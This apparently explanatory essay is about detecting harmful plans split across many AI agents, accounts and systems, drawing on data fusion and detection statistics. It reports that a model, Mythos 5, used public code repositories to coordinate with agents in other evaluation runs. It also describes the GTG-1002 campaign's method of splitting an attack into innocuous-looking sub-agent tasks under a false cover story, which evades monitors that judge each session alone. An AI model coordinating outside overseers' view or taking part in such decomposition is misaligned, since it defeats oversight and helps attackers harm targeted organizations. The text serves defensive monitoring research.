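# Detecting misbehavior that is split across many agents and systems

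## How a harmful plan can be divided so that no single monitor sees it

Distributed misbehavior is a harmful course of action split across several agents, accounts, credentials or systems. The pieces can be as small as one program listing the machines on a network and another trying a password. Each leaves a record that would look ordinary in an IT department's logs, and the harm is visible only in the sequence. Detecting it requires combining evidence, a problem that engineers in defense and computer security have worked on for decades, partly under the name of data fusion. Data fusion means combining reports from several sources into an estimate that no single source supports. AI companies now face the same problem because many copies of a language model can carry out long technical tasks at once with little supervision.

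### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operation was run by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model Claude write and run software, against about thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

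The attackers had built a framework, a program connecting the human operators to Claude. After an operator entered a target, the framework had Claude break the attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, checking whether a credential worked or extracting data, and handed these to separate Claude sub-agents. Anthropic wrote that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the sub-agents were never given the wider context. The framework kept track of the attack, decided when to move to the next phase and collected results from many sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software revealed little about their intent because most of it was open-source penetration-testing tools that real testers also use. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to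 90% of the work and that humans intervened at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2025 how Anthropic detected the operation. The attackers had spread the work over many accounts, each using its own instance of the model for one component, and had routed their traffic through a network that hid its origin. One of Anthropic's automated systems nevertheless triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe this as stitching together evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic gives few details of how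 its staff did this, though it mentions analyzing request volumes, tempo and patterns of activity.

One monitor did fire in this case, and the work across sessions established what the alert was part of. Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic's monitoring failed when the attackers decomposed their tasks. That seems too strong given Graham's testimony, which suggests that the monitoring was probably late.

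Outsiders can check little of this. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* (2025), the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders use to search for the same attacker. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence replied that the company shares them privately. The method has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found the same operating model in every class of actor the company had investigated.

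### Agents, sessions and monitors

An *agent* is a person or program that takes actions. In an *AI agent*, a language model chooses those actions. A *session* is one continuous run of an agent, or one conversation, with its own record. A *monitor* is anything that observes activity and scores or flags it, such as a fixed rule, a small classifier, or a second language model that reads the record and returns a verdict. Data-fusion researchers would call it a sensor. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor issues an *alert*.

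A *stateless* monitor judges each request or session alone. A *stateful* one also uses earlier or parallel activity, such as other sessions from the same account or similar sessions from other accounts. Brown and colleagues describe the standard monitor on an AI service as a language model that sees only the current context, which makes it stateless. Their own standard monitor caught essentially every attack that stayed within one context, while flagging 5% of harmless sessions. They then built an attack in which an orchestrating model gave pieces of a hacking task to sub-agents in separate accounts. The monitor caught this attack only 20% of the time at modest false-alarm rates.

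### Across agents, across identities, across systems

A plan can be divided *across agents* so that each agent's task is too narrow to reveal the goal. For example, one of GTG-1002's sub-agents scanned a network while another tested credentials. Agents can also make contact without a human arranging it. Anderson recounts that in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs.

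A harmful plan can be divided *across identities and credentials* because a service can identify its users only by their accounts, keys and addresses. One person with ten accounts looks like ten customers. Stolen credentials also disguise who is using the service. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case in which suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole API keys, the strings a customer's software uses to identify itself to a service. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. The AI provider's records would list those attacks under the name of the company that owned the key.

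When a plan is divided *across tools and systems*, different organizations hold the logs of its steps. In GTG-1002, the targets' security teams could not see the group researching vulnerabilities and writing exploit code, because that happened inside Anthropic's service. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, says the same of the opening stages in general, which is overstated because scanning touches the target's own machines and can leave traces there. Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude.

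GTG-1002 combined all of these ways of dividing a plan, but each requires different work from a defender. A company that runs all the agents under known names already has the records and has to compare them. If the plan is split across many accounts, the defender must first work out which accounts belong together, and if it is split across many systems, the defender must get logs from someone else.

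### When the parts are faintly suspicious, and when they are normal

How much can be learned by comparing the parts of a plan depends on how suspicious each part looks alone. For example, most people who ask to check whether a set of credentials works are administrators or testers, but attackers probably ask more often than the average user does. A good monitor should therefore score such a request as slightly more suspicious than normal but not issue an alert. Twenty of these requests against the same organization, from accounts that seem connected, are stronger evidence of an attack, because each request adds a little.

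Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, note that a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing an interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the fraudulent click and the honest one get the same score, and adding up a thousand of those scores gives both users the same total. Telling them apart requires looking at all the clicks together, including how many there are, which sites they are on, and when they happen. Sumers and colleagues criticize classifiers that reduce each interaction to a number because the number leaves out the information that would reveal the pattern.

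How a defender can detect a divided plan depends largely on whether its parts look suspicious on their own. If every part is slightly suspicious, adding up weak scores can help. If every part is normal and only the combination is harmful, the defender has to examine how the parts relate, and needs some idea of what a harmful combination looks like.

Whether part of a plan looks faintly suspicious or entirely normal depends partly on the monitor, since a better one may find signs that a weaker one misses. It also depends on the attacker, who has every reason to make each part look normal. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the orchestrator presented each hacking subtask to its sub-agent as ordinary engineering work. The tasks in GTG-1002 seem to have been faintly suspicious, because its operators needed a cover story about defensive testing, which they probably wouldn't have used if the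 tasks had raised no questions.

### Base rates and false alarms

Weak signals would be less of a problem if a defender could simply investigate all of them. Whether that is feasible depends on three quantities. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful before any monitor has looked. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are right (the monitor's precision) is

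*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a service runs 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of which are harmful. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate and 20% recall flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions and 20 of the harmful ones, so only about one in 500 alerts is correct. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reading them all takes about 1,670 hours. The table compares different monitors on the same traffic.

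| False positive rate | Recall | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 9,999 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 9,999 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,999 | 1 | 0.01% |

Perfect recall barely helps, since 99% of the alerts are still false, but cutting false positives a hundredfold helps a great deal. The last row shows the click farm. If harmful sessions look exactly like harmless ones, the monitor flags both at the same rate, so an alert is no evidence that a session is harmful.

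If the 100 harmful sessions in the first row all belong to one plan, the monitor has flagged that plan twenty times. But the twenty alerts are scattered among ten thousand others, and nothing marks them as related.

Published tests of monitors tend to hide the problem because they contain many harmful cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detectors of AI agents hijacked by instructions planted in a web page or an email. One detector ranked a random hijacked session as more suspicious than a random clean one 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were under attack, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. The percentage of correct alerts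 ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as the share of clean sessions resembling attacks changed.

Results can look much better when harmful cases are more common. The best monitor in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of rogue agents, had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, and 60% of its alerts were right when 8.1% of the cases were harmful. If only one session in 10,000 were harmful, the formula shows that 0.17% of its alerts would be right at the same two rates. That is slightly below the figure for the monitor in the first row of the table, which misses far more harmful sessions.

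The true base rate on a large AI service is not public. One analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's models have millions of users, so this figure is compatible with harm being very rare, but it is only the size of a dataset and doesn't include misuse that nobody found.

### Misses against false alarms in language-model monitors

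A defender can make a monitor more sensitive so that it misses less, but this can also increase false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 items in matched pairs, in which one response to a task misbehaves and the other does not. The misbehavior included insecure code, flattering agreement with a user's wrong answer, and exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

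The same trade-off appeared within single models, though not in all of them. When Yang and colleagues required Gemini-2.5-Flash to quote evidence for its verdicts, its misses fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarms rose from 36% to 58%. Under the same instruction, Qwen3-14B improved on both measures, with misses falling from 30% to 20% and false alarms from 39% to 36%. Asking for evidence did little to help detect flattery and bias. Yang and colleagues suspect that such misbehavior is spread through the whole response, leaving no single passage to quote, which is a smaller version of the problem with divided plans.

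Training a monitor on known misbehavior did not remove the trade-off either. After a small model was trained to spot insecure code, its miss rate on such cases fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on loophole-seeking in code rose to 86%.

The false alarm rates in this benchmark are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because each harmless item closely resembles a harmful one. Yang and colleagues also favored cheap models, and stronger ones have appeared since. But even a monitor with a false positive rate of 1%, far below most in the benchmark, produces the ten thousand false alerts in the worked example.

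Combining evidence might help, either by picking out the twenty alerts that belong together or by finding a pattern in sessions that set off no alert. But it also creates new chances for error, because a million sessions form about 500 billion pairs, and many harmless pairs will look related by chance. Can combined evidence reveal what each monitor misses, and how many false alarms would it produce?

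## Data fusion, from military sensors to computer networks

A warship of the 1980s carried radar, sonar and receivers for enemy signals, and its crew needed to combine their data into a single picture. In 1985 the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a committee overseeing research and development for the US Department of Defense, set up a group to coordinate work on this problem. Its chairman, Franklin White, complained in the slides *Data Fusion Group Perspective* (about 1998) that everyone thought fusion was unique to their own program and that engineers designed every new system from scratch.

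The group's remedy was the JDL model, a shared description of what fusion systems do. Its numbered levels run from raw signals up to managing the fusion system itself. When a plan is split across agents, the model helps separate what each agent did from how the agents are related and whether the result is harmful.

### The five levels

The first version, from the late 1980s, had four levels, which covered objects, situations, threats and refinement of the fusion process. White (1991), in *Data Fusion Lexicon*, defined the first three levels by what they produce: positions and identities, relationships among entities, and threat assessments. In 1999 Alan Steinberg, Christopher Bowman and White published a revision. They added Level 0 for signals, which the first version had handled in an unnumbered preprocessing step, and broadened "threat" to "impact" so that the model would also fit work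 outside the military.

*Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) made further proposals, including defining each level by what it associates and what it estimates, roughly as in this table.

| Level | Input | What the system matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, signals | Raw measurements, such as radar pulses or lines in a log | Measurements with a signal or feature | Signals and their properties |
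| 1, objects | Signals and reports from several sensors | Observations with an object | Each object's identity, location and activity |
| 2, situations | Objects and what the system knows about them | Objects with other objects | Relations, such as who commands or supplies whom |
| 3, impact | Situations and possible courses of action | Situations with the goals of those involved | Likely consequences, including threats |
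| 4, process | The system's needs and the available sensors | Sensors and other resources with tasks | Decisions about what to observe or process next |

When the target is an air-defense site, a receiver at Level 0 picks a series of radar pulses out of the noise. At Level 1, the system decides that the pulses and a satellite image come from the same vehicle, a fire-control radar. *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (Steinberg, 2006) uses such a radar to illustrate Level 2. If the radar belongs to a missile battery, there are probably launchers nearby, even if no sensor has picked them up. At Level 3, analysts work out which aircraft the battery could hit, and at Level 4 they might send a drone to look for the launchers.

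Level 4 has never fitted the model well. Llinas and colleagues crossed it out of their own table because deciding where to point a sensor is management, whereas the other levels estimate something about the world. Five of the model's developers revisited Level 4 in *Perspectives on Information Fusion* (2023), the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion. They preferred to define it as a system's assessment of its own state and performance, but still called it "an awkward fit".

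Level 2 matters most for divided plans. Steinberg points out that an analyst generally can't infer a relation from facts about each party alone. Knowing that someone is healthy, wealthy and wise doesn't reveal whom they married. In the same way, a monitor that judges every agent perfectly on its own still can't establish that two of them are working together. That takes a different kind of record, for example that one agent opened a file the other had written. Steinberg writes such a record as

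(*r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *h*, *k*, *p*),

meaning that relation *r* holds among the entities *x*₁ to *x*ₙ at place *h* and time *k* with probability *p*. One relation can also suggest another, so that two agents who communicate may be cooperating. Inside a company this inference wouldn't help much, since nearly all agents that communicate are cooperating on something harmless.

Level 2 was one of the less developed parts of the field. White's slides rate Level 1 as relatively mature, Levels 2 and 3 as relatively immature, and Level 4 as very immature. A decade later, the Air Force Research Laboratory (2009) reported on a research program, much of it about computer security, to fill gaps at Levels 2 to 4.

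### Inside a fusion node

A fusion system usually combines data at many points, called *fusion nodes*. *Data Fusion & Resource Management Dual Node Network Association Hypothesis Evaluation* (Bowman, 2020) divides a node's work into three steps, which can occur at any level.

The node first puts its data on a *common reference*. For radar, it converts every report to the same clock and map coordinates. In a computer network, the system has to reconcile time zones and recognize that "jsmith" in one log is employee 4471 in another. It also has to make confidence scores comparable, because a score of 0.9 from one monitor may be weaker evidence than 0.6 from another. Llinas and colleagues add that most fusion formulas treat all sources as equally reliable, which is often wrong.

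*Association* is the decision about which reports belong together. The node generates possible groupings, scores them and selects one or more. In the simplest version of Bowman's scheme, it picks the grouping *H* with the highest probability given the reports, which by Bayes' rule means the largest value of

*P*(reports | *H*) × *P*(*H*).

The first factor is how well the grouping explains the reports, and the second is how plausible it was beforehand.

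*Estimation* then uses the selected grouping to infer a property of the object or situation, such as an aircraft's course or the purpose of a set of sessions. The next section covers the formulas for combining the evidence within a group.

### Why association is the hard step

Bowman calls association, the grouping of reports by the object they describe, the core of data fusion. One reason is the number of possible groupings. If each report belongs to exactly one object, there are 115,975 ways to group ten reports and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty, so a working system has to discard most of them without scoring them. A report can also belong to more than one object. Bowman notes that one blurred radar report may cover two aircraft. Similarly, two people may share one credential.

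Physics limits which radar reports can come from the same aircraft. A jet flying at 250 meters per second moves only 1.25 kilometers in five seconds, so a tracker following it can ignore every new report outside a small region. The tracker can still confuse two aircraft whose paths cross, but most wrong groupings are physically impossible. Accounts have no such limits, so one can sit idle for a month and then become active in two countries at once. An account's owner also chooses many of the features a defender might use to recognize it.

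The base-rate problem is also worse for pairs of sessions than for single sessions. If the 100 harmful sessions in the earlier example of a million all belong to one plan, they form 4,950 of about 500 billion pairs, or roughly one in 100 million. For two sessions that share a trait to have a 50% chance of both belonging to the plan, the trait must be about 100 million times as common among the plan's pairs as among other pairs. A shared programming language falls far short of that threshold, but a shared stolen key might meet it, depending on how many people use the key.

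Errors in association carry over into estimation. If the system attributes twenty sessions from one plan to twenty unrelated customers, it will describe each as an ordinary customer and miss the plan. The task is also somewhat circular, because the best evidence that the sessions belong together may be the plan they add up to, and the system can recognize the plan only after grouping them. Bowman lists methods that choose the grouping and the estimate jointly, which is probably the right approach. But these methods need a model of what a harmful plan looks like to calculate how well a plan explains the reports.

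Llinas and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2004, when the US military was turning its attention to terrorist cells. Fusion systems had relied on signatures that laboratories built by studying an adversary's equipment, and the paper argues that these would not be enough against people who changed their tactics and targets unpredictably. It proposes that analysts search contacts and financial exchanges for suspicious patterns, generalize what they find into a model, and test the model on further cases, after which the fusion system looks for new instances automatically. Finding the patterns still took a lot of manual work, and somebody has to find one plan, as Anthropic's investigators did with GTG-1002, before the system can detect others like it.

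### From radar to network sensors

The first widely known proposals to use data fusion in computer security came at the end of the 1990s. *A Glimpse into the Future of ID* (Bass and Gruber, 1999) compared a packet of data crossing the internet to an aircraft crossing airspace. Bass ran a network-security consultancy and Gruber commanded a US Air Force communications squadron, which may explain the comparison. They thought the intrusion-detection systems of the time, which mostly matched known patterns or looked for statistical anomalies, could not detect complex attacks with several sources and targets. Much of their argument came from an article that Bass later published as *Intrusion Detection Systems and Multisensor Data Fusion* (2000).

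Their design replaces radar with network sensors, including programs that record traffic, system logs and existing intrusion detectors. It also uses databases of known threats and normal user behavior. The system cleans and filters the raw data, then lines up observations in time and assigns them to objects. At the next stage, which corresponds to Level 2, it looks for groups of objects with coordinated behavior, a common origin, common targets or similar rates of attack. The output is an estimate of who is attacking, what they are doing and how much damage they could cause.

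That list of clues describes divided plans surprisingly well for an article from 1999. For example, twenty accounts that probe the same company share a target, whatever names they use. But each clue also fits harmless groups. Employees in one office have a common origin, and a popular website is a common target for millions of people. Bass and Gruber had not built their system, so they did not test how often it would confuse harmless groups with divided plans, and they acknowledged that their predictions were uncertain.

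Bass and Gruber calculated that a router handling 100,000 packets per second and logging 14 bytes about each produces 1.4 megabytes of records every second, or about 120 gigabytes a day. They therefore wanted each sensor to reduce its data before sending anything to the center. This saves money, but a sensor that discards whatever looks normal will discard most of the evidence of a plan made of normal steps, and the fusion center can't recover it.

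They also worried about speed. If a packet reaches its destination in 30 milliseconds, a system can stop it only by deciding faster than that. A divided plan often takes hours or weeks, so the defender has more time but must keep detailed records for longer.

Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, extended multisensor fusion to grouping security alerts, which has its own section below. Giacobe (2010), in *Application of the JDL data fusion process model for cyber security*, worked through the model's processes for network defense. *Data fusion in cyber security* (2012) warns against jumping to the more exciting inferences at Levels 2 and 3 before extracting basic entities from the logs. This seems right, since a system can't relate entities it hasn't identified, such as the account behind an action.

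### Three agents in one company

Suppose a company runs three AI agents. A support agent reads customer records, a formatting agent converts files for other teams, and a partner agent sends files to an outside delivery firm. Each agent has permission to do its task. One night the support agent reads 4,000 records, the formatting agent turns them into a spreadsheet, and the partner agent uploads the spreadsheet to the delivery firm. The firm is supposed to receive only names and addresses for current orders.

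At level 0, the system receives thousands of lines from the database log, along with records of a file conversion and an upload. It combines the database lines into a single event, a bulk read of 4,000 records. Bulk reads happen most nights, because the support agent also writes a daily summary.

At level 1, the system matches each event to an agent. This is easy if every agent has its own credential. If the database log shows only an account that several programs share, the system has to use task records or timing to work out which program read the data. Either way, it finds three agents doing their usual jobs and has no reason to raise an alert about any of them.

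At level 2, the system looks for relations among the agents and finds that the uploaded spreadsheet contains the records the support agent read. The harm first becomes visible here, because only the whole chain shows customer data leaving the company.

The company needs a log that links each file the formatting agent produced to the file it came from. Provenance graphs store this kind of causal record. Programs often identify files by a fingerprint calculated from their contents, but reformatting a file changes its fingerprint. Without the log, the system could try to match files by time and size, but if the agent converts 200 files a night, that will link the upload to several possible sources.

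At level 3, the system compares the flow of data with the company's goals and rules. To do this it needs the contract with the delivery firm, because the same transfer to a payment processor might be acceptable. Steinberg, borrowing from earlier work, treats a threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent. The agents' permissions give them the capability, and the connection to the delivery firm gives them the opportunity. Intent is much harder to establish, because an attacker may have planted instructions, an agent may have pursued a goal of its own, or an employee may have written a careless request. The company can block the upload without knowing which of these happened.

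*Level 4.* The company might respond by logging every conversion and holding large uploads until someone has reviewed them.

A scanner that reads outgoing files could have caught this upload without fusion if the records were still recognizable after the reformatting. Scanning would often be cheaper than fusion, so a company should probably try it first. Fusion becomes necessary when the final step looks normal even to a scanner that reads its contents.

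### Criticisms of the model

The example places the problem at Level 2 but doesn't solve it. The JDL model is a list of functions, so it gives no algorithm for linking the files and no estimate of how many false links to expect. It also isn't an architecture, as Llinas and colleagues acknowledge, so engineers still have to decide where to combine the data and which records to send there. *Knowledge Processing Middleware* (2005), which presents a fusion system for unmanned aircraft, notes the gap between a list of functions like this and a deployed system.

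The level names also cause confusion. Passmore (2026), in *Reclassifying Fusion*, cataloged 1,647 fusion methods and counted at least ten naming conventions in use at the same time. People trained on the JDL model use "Level 2" to mean assessing a situation, but people who work on image fusion often use it to mean combining image features. The numbers also imply a fixed sequence, although a system can assess impact directly from Level 1 estimates or use a Level 2 result to improve Level 1. Putting data on a common map has no level, even though Passmore says that errors there are often the main cause of failure in military surveillance systems. *Multi-Sensor Data and Knowledge Fusion* (2020) also criticizes the level definitions as too broad.

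Passmore prefers to name methods by the type of entity and the type of operation, though by Passmore's own count at least ten other conventions already exist. The search for the chain of agents would become "Relational.Detection", which is clearer than "Level 2 fusion".

The model's defenders reply that they were trying to supply a common vocabulary. White's lexicon states this purpose, and Llinas and colleagues describe the model as a common frame of reference. The ISIF retrospective says of the levels, "We made it up." It welcomes revisions and points out that the original diagram let data flow freely among the levels, so the fixed sequence was never part of the design. I think this answers most of the complaints about algorithms and architecture, but it is a weaker answer to Passmore, because a vocabulary with ten versions is no longer fully shared.

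Better names also wouldn't fix the model's problem with short-lived accounts. The model was developed around ships, aircraft and vehicles, which persist between observations and are expensive to replace. Its developers have since widened "entity" to mean anything whose state one might want to estimate, which includes accounts. But a tracker benefits from following one object for a long time, and an attacker can abandon an account after an hour and open another. Level 1 may then produce an accurate history of every account but no information about the person using them.

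This hardly matters in the three-agent company, but an AI service has to treat the actor behind the accounts as another entity to infer, from evidence that the actor partly controls. It also can't assume it knows which side an account is on. Steinberg writes that "Allegiance is a matter of estimation" in military networks, where some sources of information may be deceptive or have private agendas.

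## The statistics of adding up weak signals

After a fusion system has grouped some reports, it has to work out how strong their combined evidence is. Statisticians have solved simple versions of this problem exactly. Adding up weak signals works well if the defender already knows which agents belong together, but much less well if the defender has to find them among many others.

Suppose a monitor gives every agent a suspicion score. The scores of harmless agents follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Thirty-six agents are colluding, and their scores follow the same curve shifted up by 0.5. The monitor issues an alert when a score passes 3. A harmless agent's score does this about 0.13% of the time and a colluding agent's about 0.6% of the time, so the monitor misses each colluding agent more than 99% of the time.

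### The Chair–Varshney rule

A *fusion center* combines reports from many monitors into one decision. In the simplest case, each monitor reports only yes or no. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine such reports when the monitors themselves are fixed. If monitor *i* has recall *r*ᵢ and false positive rate *f*ᵢ, the center keeps a running total in which

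- a yes adds ln(*r*ᵢ / *f*ᵢ), and
- a no adds ln((1 − *r*ᵢ) / (1 − *f*ᵢ)), which is negative for any useful monitor.

The center decides that there is a harmful plan if the total passes a threshold. The ratio inside each logarithm is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the report is if there is a plan than if there isn't. The probabilities of independent reports multiply, so the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the right threshold is ln((1 − *b*) / *b*), where *b* is the base rate, so the center needs more evidence when plans are rarer.

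For example, a monitor with 20% recall and a 1% false positive rate adds 3.0 for a yes but subtracts only 0.2 for a no, because most plans get a no whether or not they are harmful. With 90% recall, a yes would add 4.5 and a no would subtract 2.3. A monitor that flags harmful and harmless cases at the same rate always adds zero, as Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues point out in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026).

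To use the rule, the center must know each monitor's error rates, the base rate and how harmful each kind of mistake is, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes. It must also be able to trust the reports, which it can't do if some monitors deliberately misreport. An AI company can estimate false positive rates from ordinary traffic, but it can measure recall only on attacks that it has found or staged. Weights based on that recall will probably be too high for other kinds of attack.

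### What the fusion center loses by seeing only alerts

For the 36 agents, a yes adds 1.53 and a no subtracts 0.005. Because every agent's report has the same weights, the rule reduces to counting alerts, as Viswanathan and Varshney explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (1997). But alerts are rare, averaging 0.22 for the 36 colluders and 0.05 for 36 harmless agents. If the center flags the group after a single alert, it catches the colluders 20% of the time and flags a harmless group 4.7% of the time.

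The center does far better if it knows the 36 belong together and sees their scores. The sum of 36 harmless scores has a standard deviation of 6, and the colluders raise the sum by 36 × 0.5 = 18, or 3 standard deviations. At the same false positive rate of 4.7%, the center catches them 91% of the time by using the sum. Adding works because the shift grows in proportion to the group's size, while the noise grows only with the square root of that size.

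Most of the loss comes from the threshold of 3 rather than from the yes/no format. Suppose each monitor instead reports yes for any score above 0.25, which 60% of colluders and 40% of harmless agents pass. The center then receives an average of about 21.6 yeses from the colluders and 14.4 from a harmless group, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations. At a false positive rate of about 4%, it catches the colluders roughly three quarters of the time. A fusion center can use these reports even though no analyst could read alerts on 40% of harmless agents. A company that passes on only the alerts it designed for human readers therefore discards most of its evidence.

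Sending more than one bit helps further. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, found that a few extra bits describing the quality of each decision brought performance close to that of a center with all the raw data. Engineers had good reason to avoid this in radio networks, because sending full scores uses more bandwidth and battery power, as Abdelkader and colleagues explain. That reason doesn't apply to software monitors, since storing a score takes hardly more space than storing a yes.

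Even the full sum may not justify an accusation. If the 36 scores add up to exactly 18, the likelihood ratio is about 90. The chance that the group is colluding is then about 48% if one group in a hundred colludes, but still below 1% if one in ten thousand does. This is enough evidence to choose which groups to investigate, but usually not enough to ban a group.

### When harmless agents share a cause

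The Chair–Varshney rule assumes that once we know whether the agents are harmless or colluding, their reports are independent, so a high score for one doesn't make a high score for another more likely. This assumption can easily fail for agents in one company. If 36 agents are moving the same database, one odd but harmless instruction from their manager could raise all their scores.

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the scores of every two agents in the group raises the standard deviation of the sum from 6 to 12.7, so the colluders' shift of 18 falls from 3 standard deviations to 1.4. A center that didn't know about the correlation and flagged any sum above 18 would flag 7.9% of harmless groups instead of the 0.13% it expected.

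Kam, Zhu and Gray extended the rule to dependent reports in *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992). Their version includes the correlations among every pair of reports, every triple and so on, and it becomes the original rule when these are all zero. For 36 reports there are nearly 69 billion such correlations, so nobody could estimate them all. A more practical approach is to compare the group's sum with the sums of other real teams doing similar work, since those sums reflect whatever correlation is normal.

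### Hiding 36 agents among 10,000

All of this assumes that the center knows which 36 scores to add. If the colluders could be anywhere among 10,000 agents and the center adds all 10,000 scores, the sum has a standard deviation of 100, so the same shift of 18 is only 0.18 standard deviations. It would take 600 colluders to shift the total by 3 standard deviations. The number needed grows with the square root of the number of agents, so coordinated agents can stay hidden more easily in a larger population.

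The total is also very sensitive to errors in the defender's estimate of normal behavior. If the average harmless score were 0.0018 higher than the defender believed, the total would rise as much as it does with 36 colluders. A software update could easily cause a change of that size.

The center could search for the group of 36 agents with the highest total score. There are about 10¹⁰² possible groups, but the best one is easy to find because it is simply the 36 agents with the highest individual scores. However, among 10,000 harmless agents, the top 36 have an average score of about 3.0 by chance. The real colluders average only 0.5, so the search will almost always choose the wrong agents.

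### Higher criticism

A defender can instead test only whether the 10,000 scores include an unusual group, without trying to identify its members. The statistician John Tukey suggested a way to do this in class notes from 1976, using a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level. The psychologist is delighted until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

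Tukey called the resulting test *higher criticism*. It compares the share of tests that are significant at some level α with the share that chance would produce:

HC(α) = √*n* × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Here *n* is the number of tests, and dividing by the last term expresses the excess in standard deviations. Tukey suggested treating values of 2 or more as significant. The psychologist's result is −0.43, which is no evidence of any real effect.

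Tukey's version used a single level. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, proposed trying a whole range of levels and taking the largest value, because the defender doesn't know in advance where the excess will appear. One of their examples is covert communication that adds a little power to a few radio frequencies, which may change over time. To apply the test to agents, the defender

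1. converts each score into a p-value, the probability that a harmless agent would score at least that high,
2. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest,
3. compares the *i*th smallest p-value with *i*/*n*, using the formula above with that p-value as α, and
4. keeps the largest result.

The calculation takes little compute because it is mostly sorting. But taking the largest of many values makes a high result more likely by chance, so a cutoff of 2 is too low. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), found in simulations that a 5% false positive rate requires a cutoff of about 3.2 for both 5,000 and 25,000 tests. That cutoff is for a version that ignores p-values below 1/*n*, which behave erratically.

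Donoho and Jin showed that for weak signals in very large samples, the best threshold for counting high scores is twice the colluders' average shift. Fewer agents of either kind score that high, but the number of harmless agents falls faster. If the 36 colluders had a shift of 2, about 18 of them would score above 2, but so would 227 harmless agents, and the excess would be 1.2 standard deviations. Above 3.3 there would be, on average, 3.5 colluders and 4.8 harmless agents, and the excess would rise to 1.6 standard deviations. With 10,000 agents, the best threshold is near 3.3 rather than 4 because the theoretical answer holds only for much larger samples.

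With the original shift of 0.5, even the best threshold, around 0.7, does slightly worse than the plain total. At that threshold, the colluders raise the count by only 0.15 standard deviations.

### The detection boundary

Could a cleverer test find them? Donoho and Jin describe a boundary, based on earlier work by Yuri Ingster, below which every test fails. They write the share of colluders as *n*^(−β), so a larger β means a rarer group, and the shift as √(2*s* ln *n*), so a larger *s* means a stronger signal. For β between 1/2 and 1, the boundary is

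- *s** = β − 1/2, if 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4,
- *s** = (1 − √(1 − β))², if 3/4 < β < 1.

If *s* is above *s**, the best test's false positive rate and miss rate both approach zero as *n* grows. If *s* is below *s**, their sum approaches 1, which is no better than flipping a coin. The best test is the likelihood ratio test, which requires knowing β and *s*. Donoho and Jin's main result is that higher criticism, which does not require either value, also has both error rates approach zero whenever *s* is above *s**.

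When the group is very rare (β above 3/4), the evidence is in the most extreme scores, and checking only the highest score works as well as any other method. When the group is larger, the evidence is spread over many moderately high scores, so checking only the highest will miss groups that higher criticism can find. The table gives the boundary for 10,000 agents.

| Colluders among 10,000 | β | Shift at the boundary | Shift needed when using only the highest score |
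|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 36 | 0.61 | 1.43 | 1.61 |
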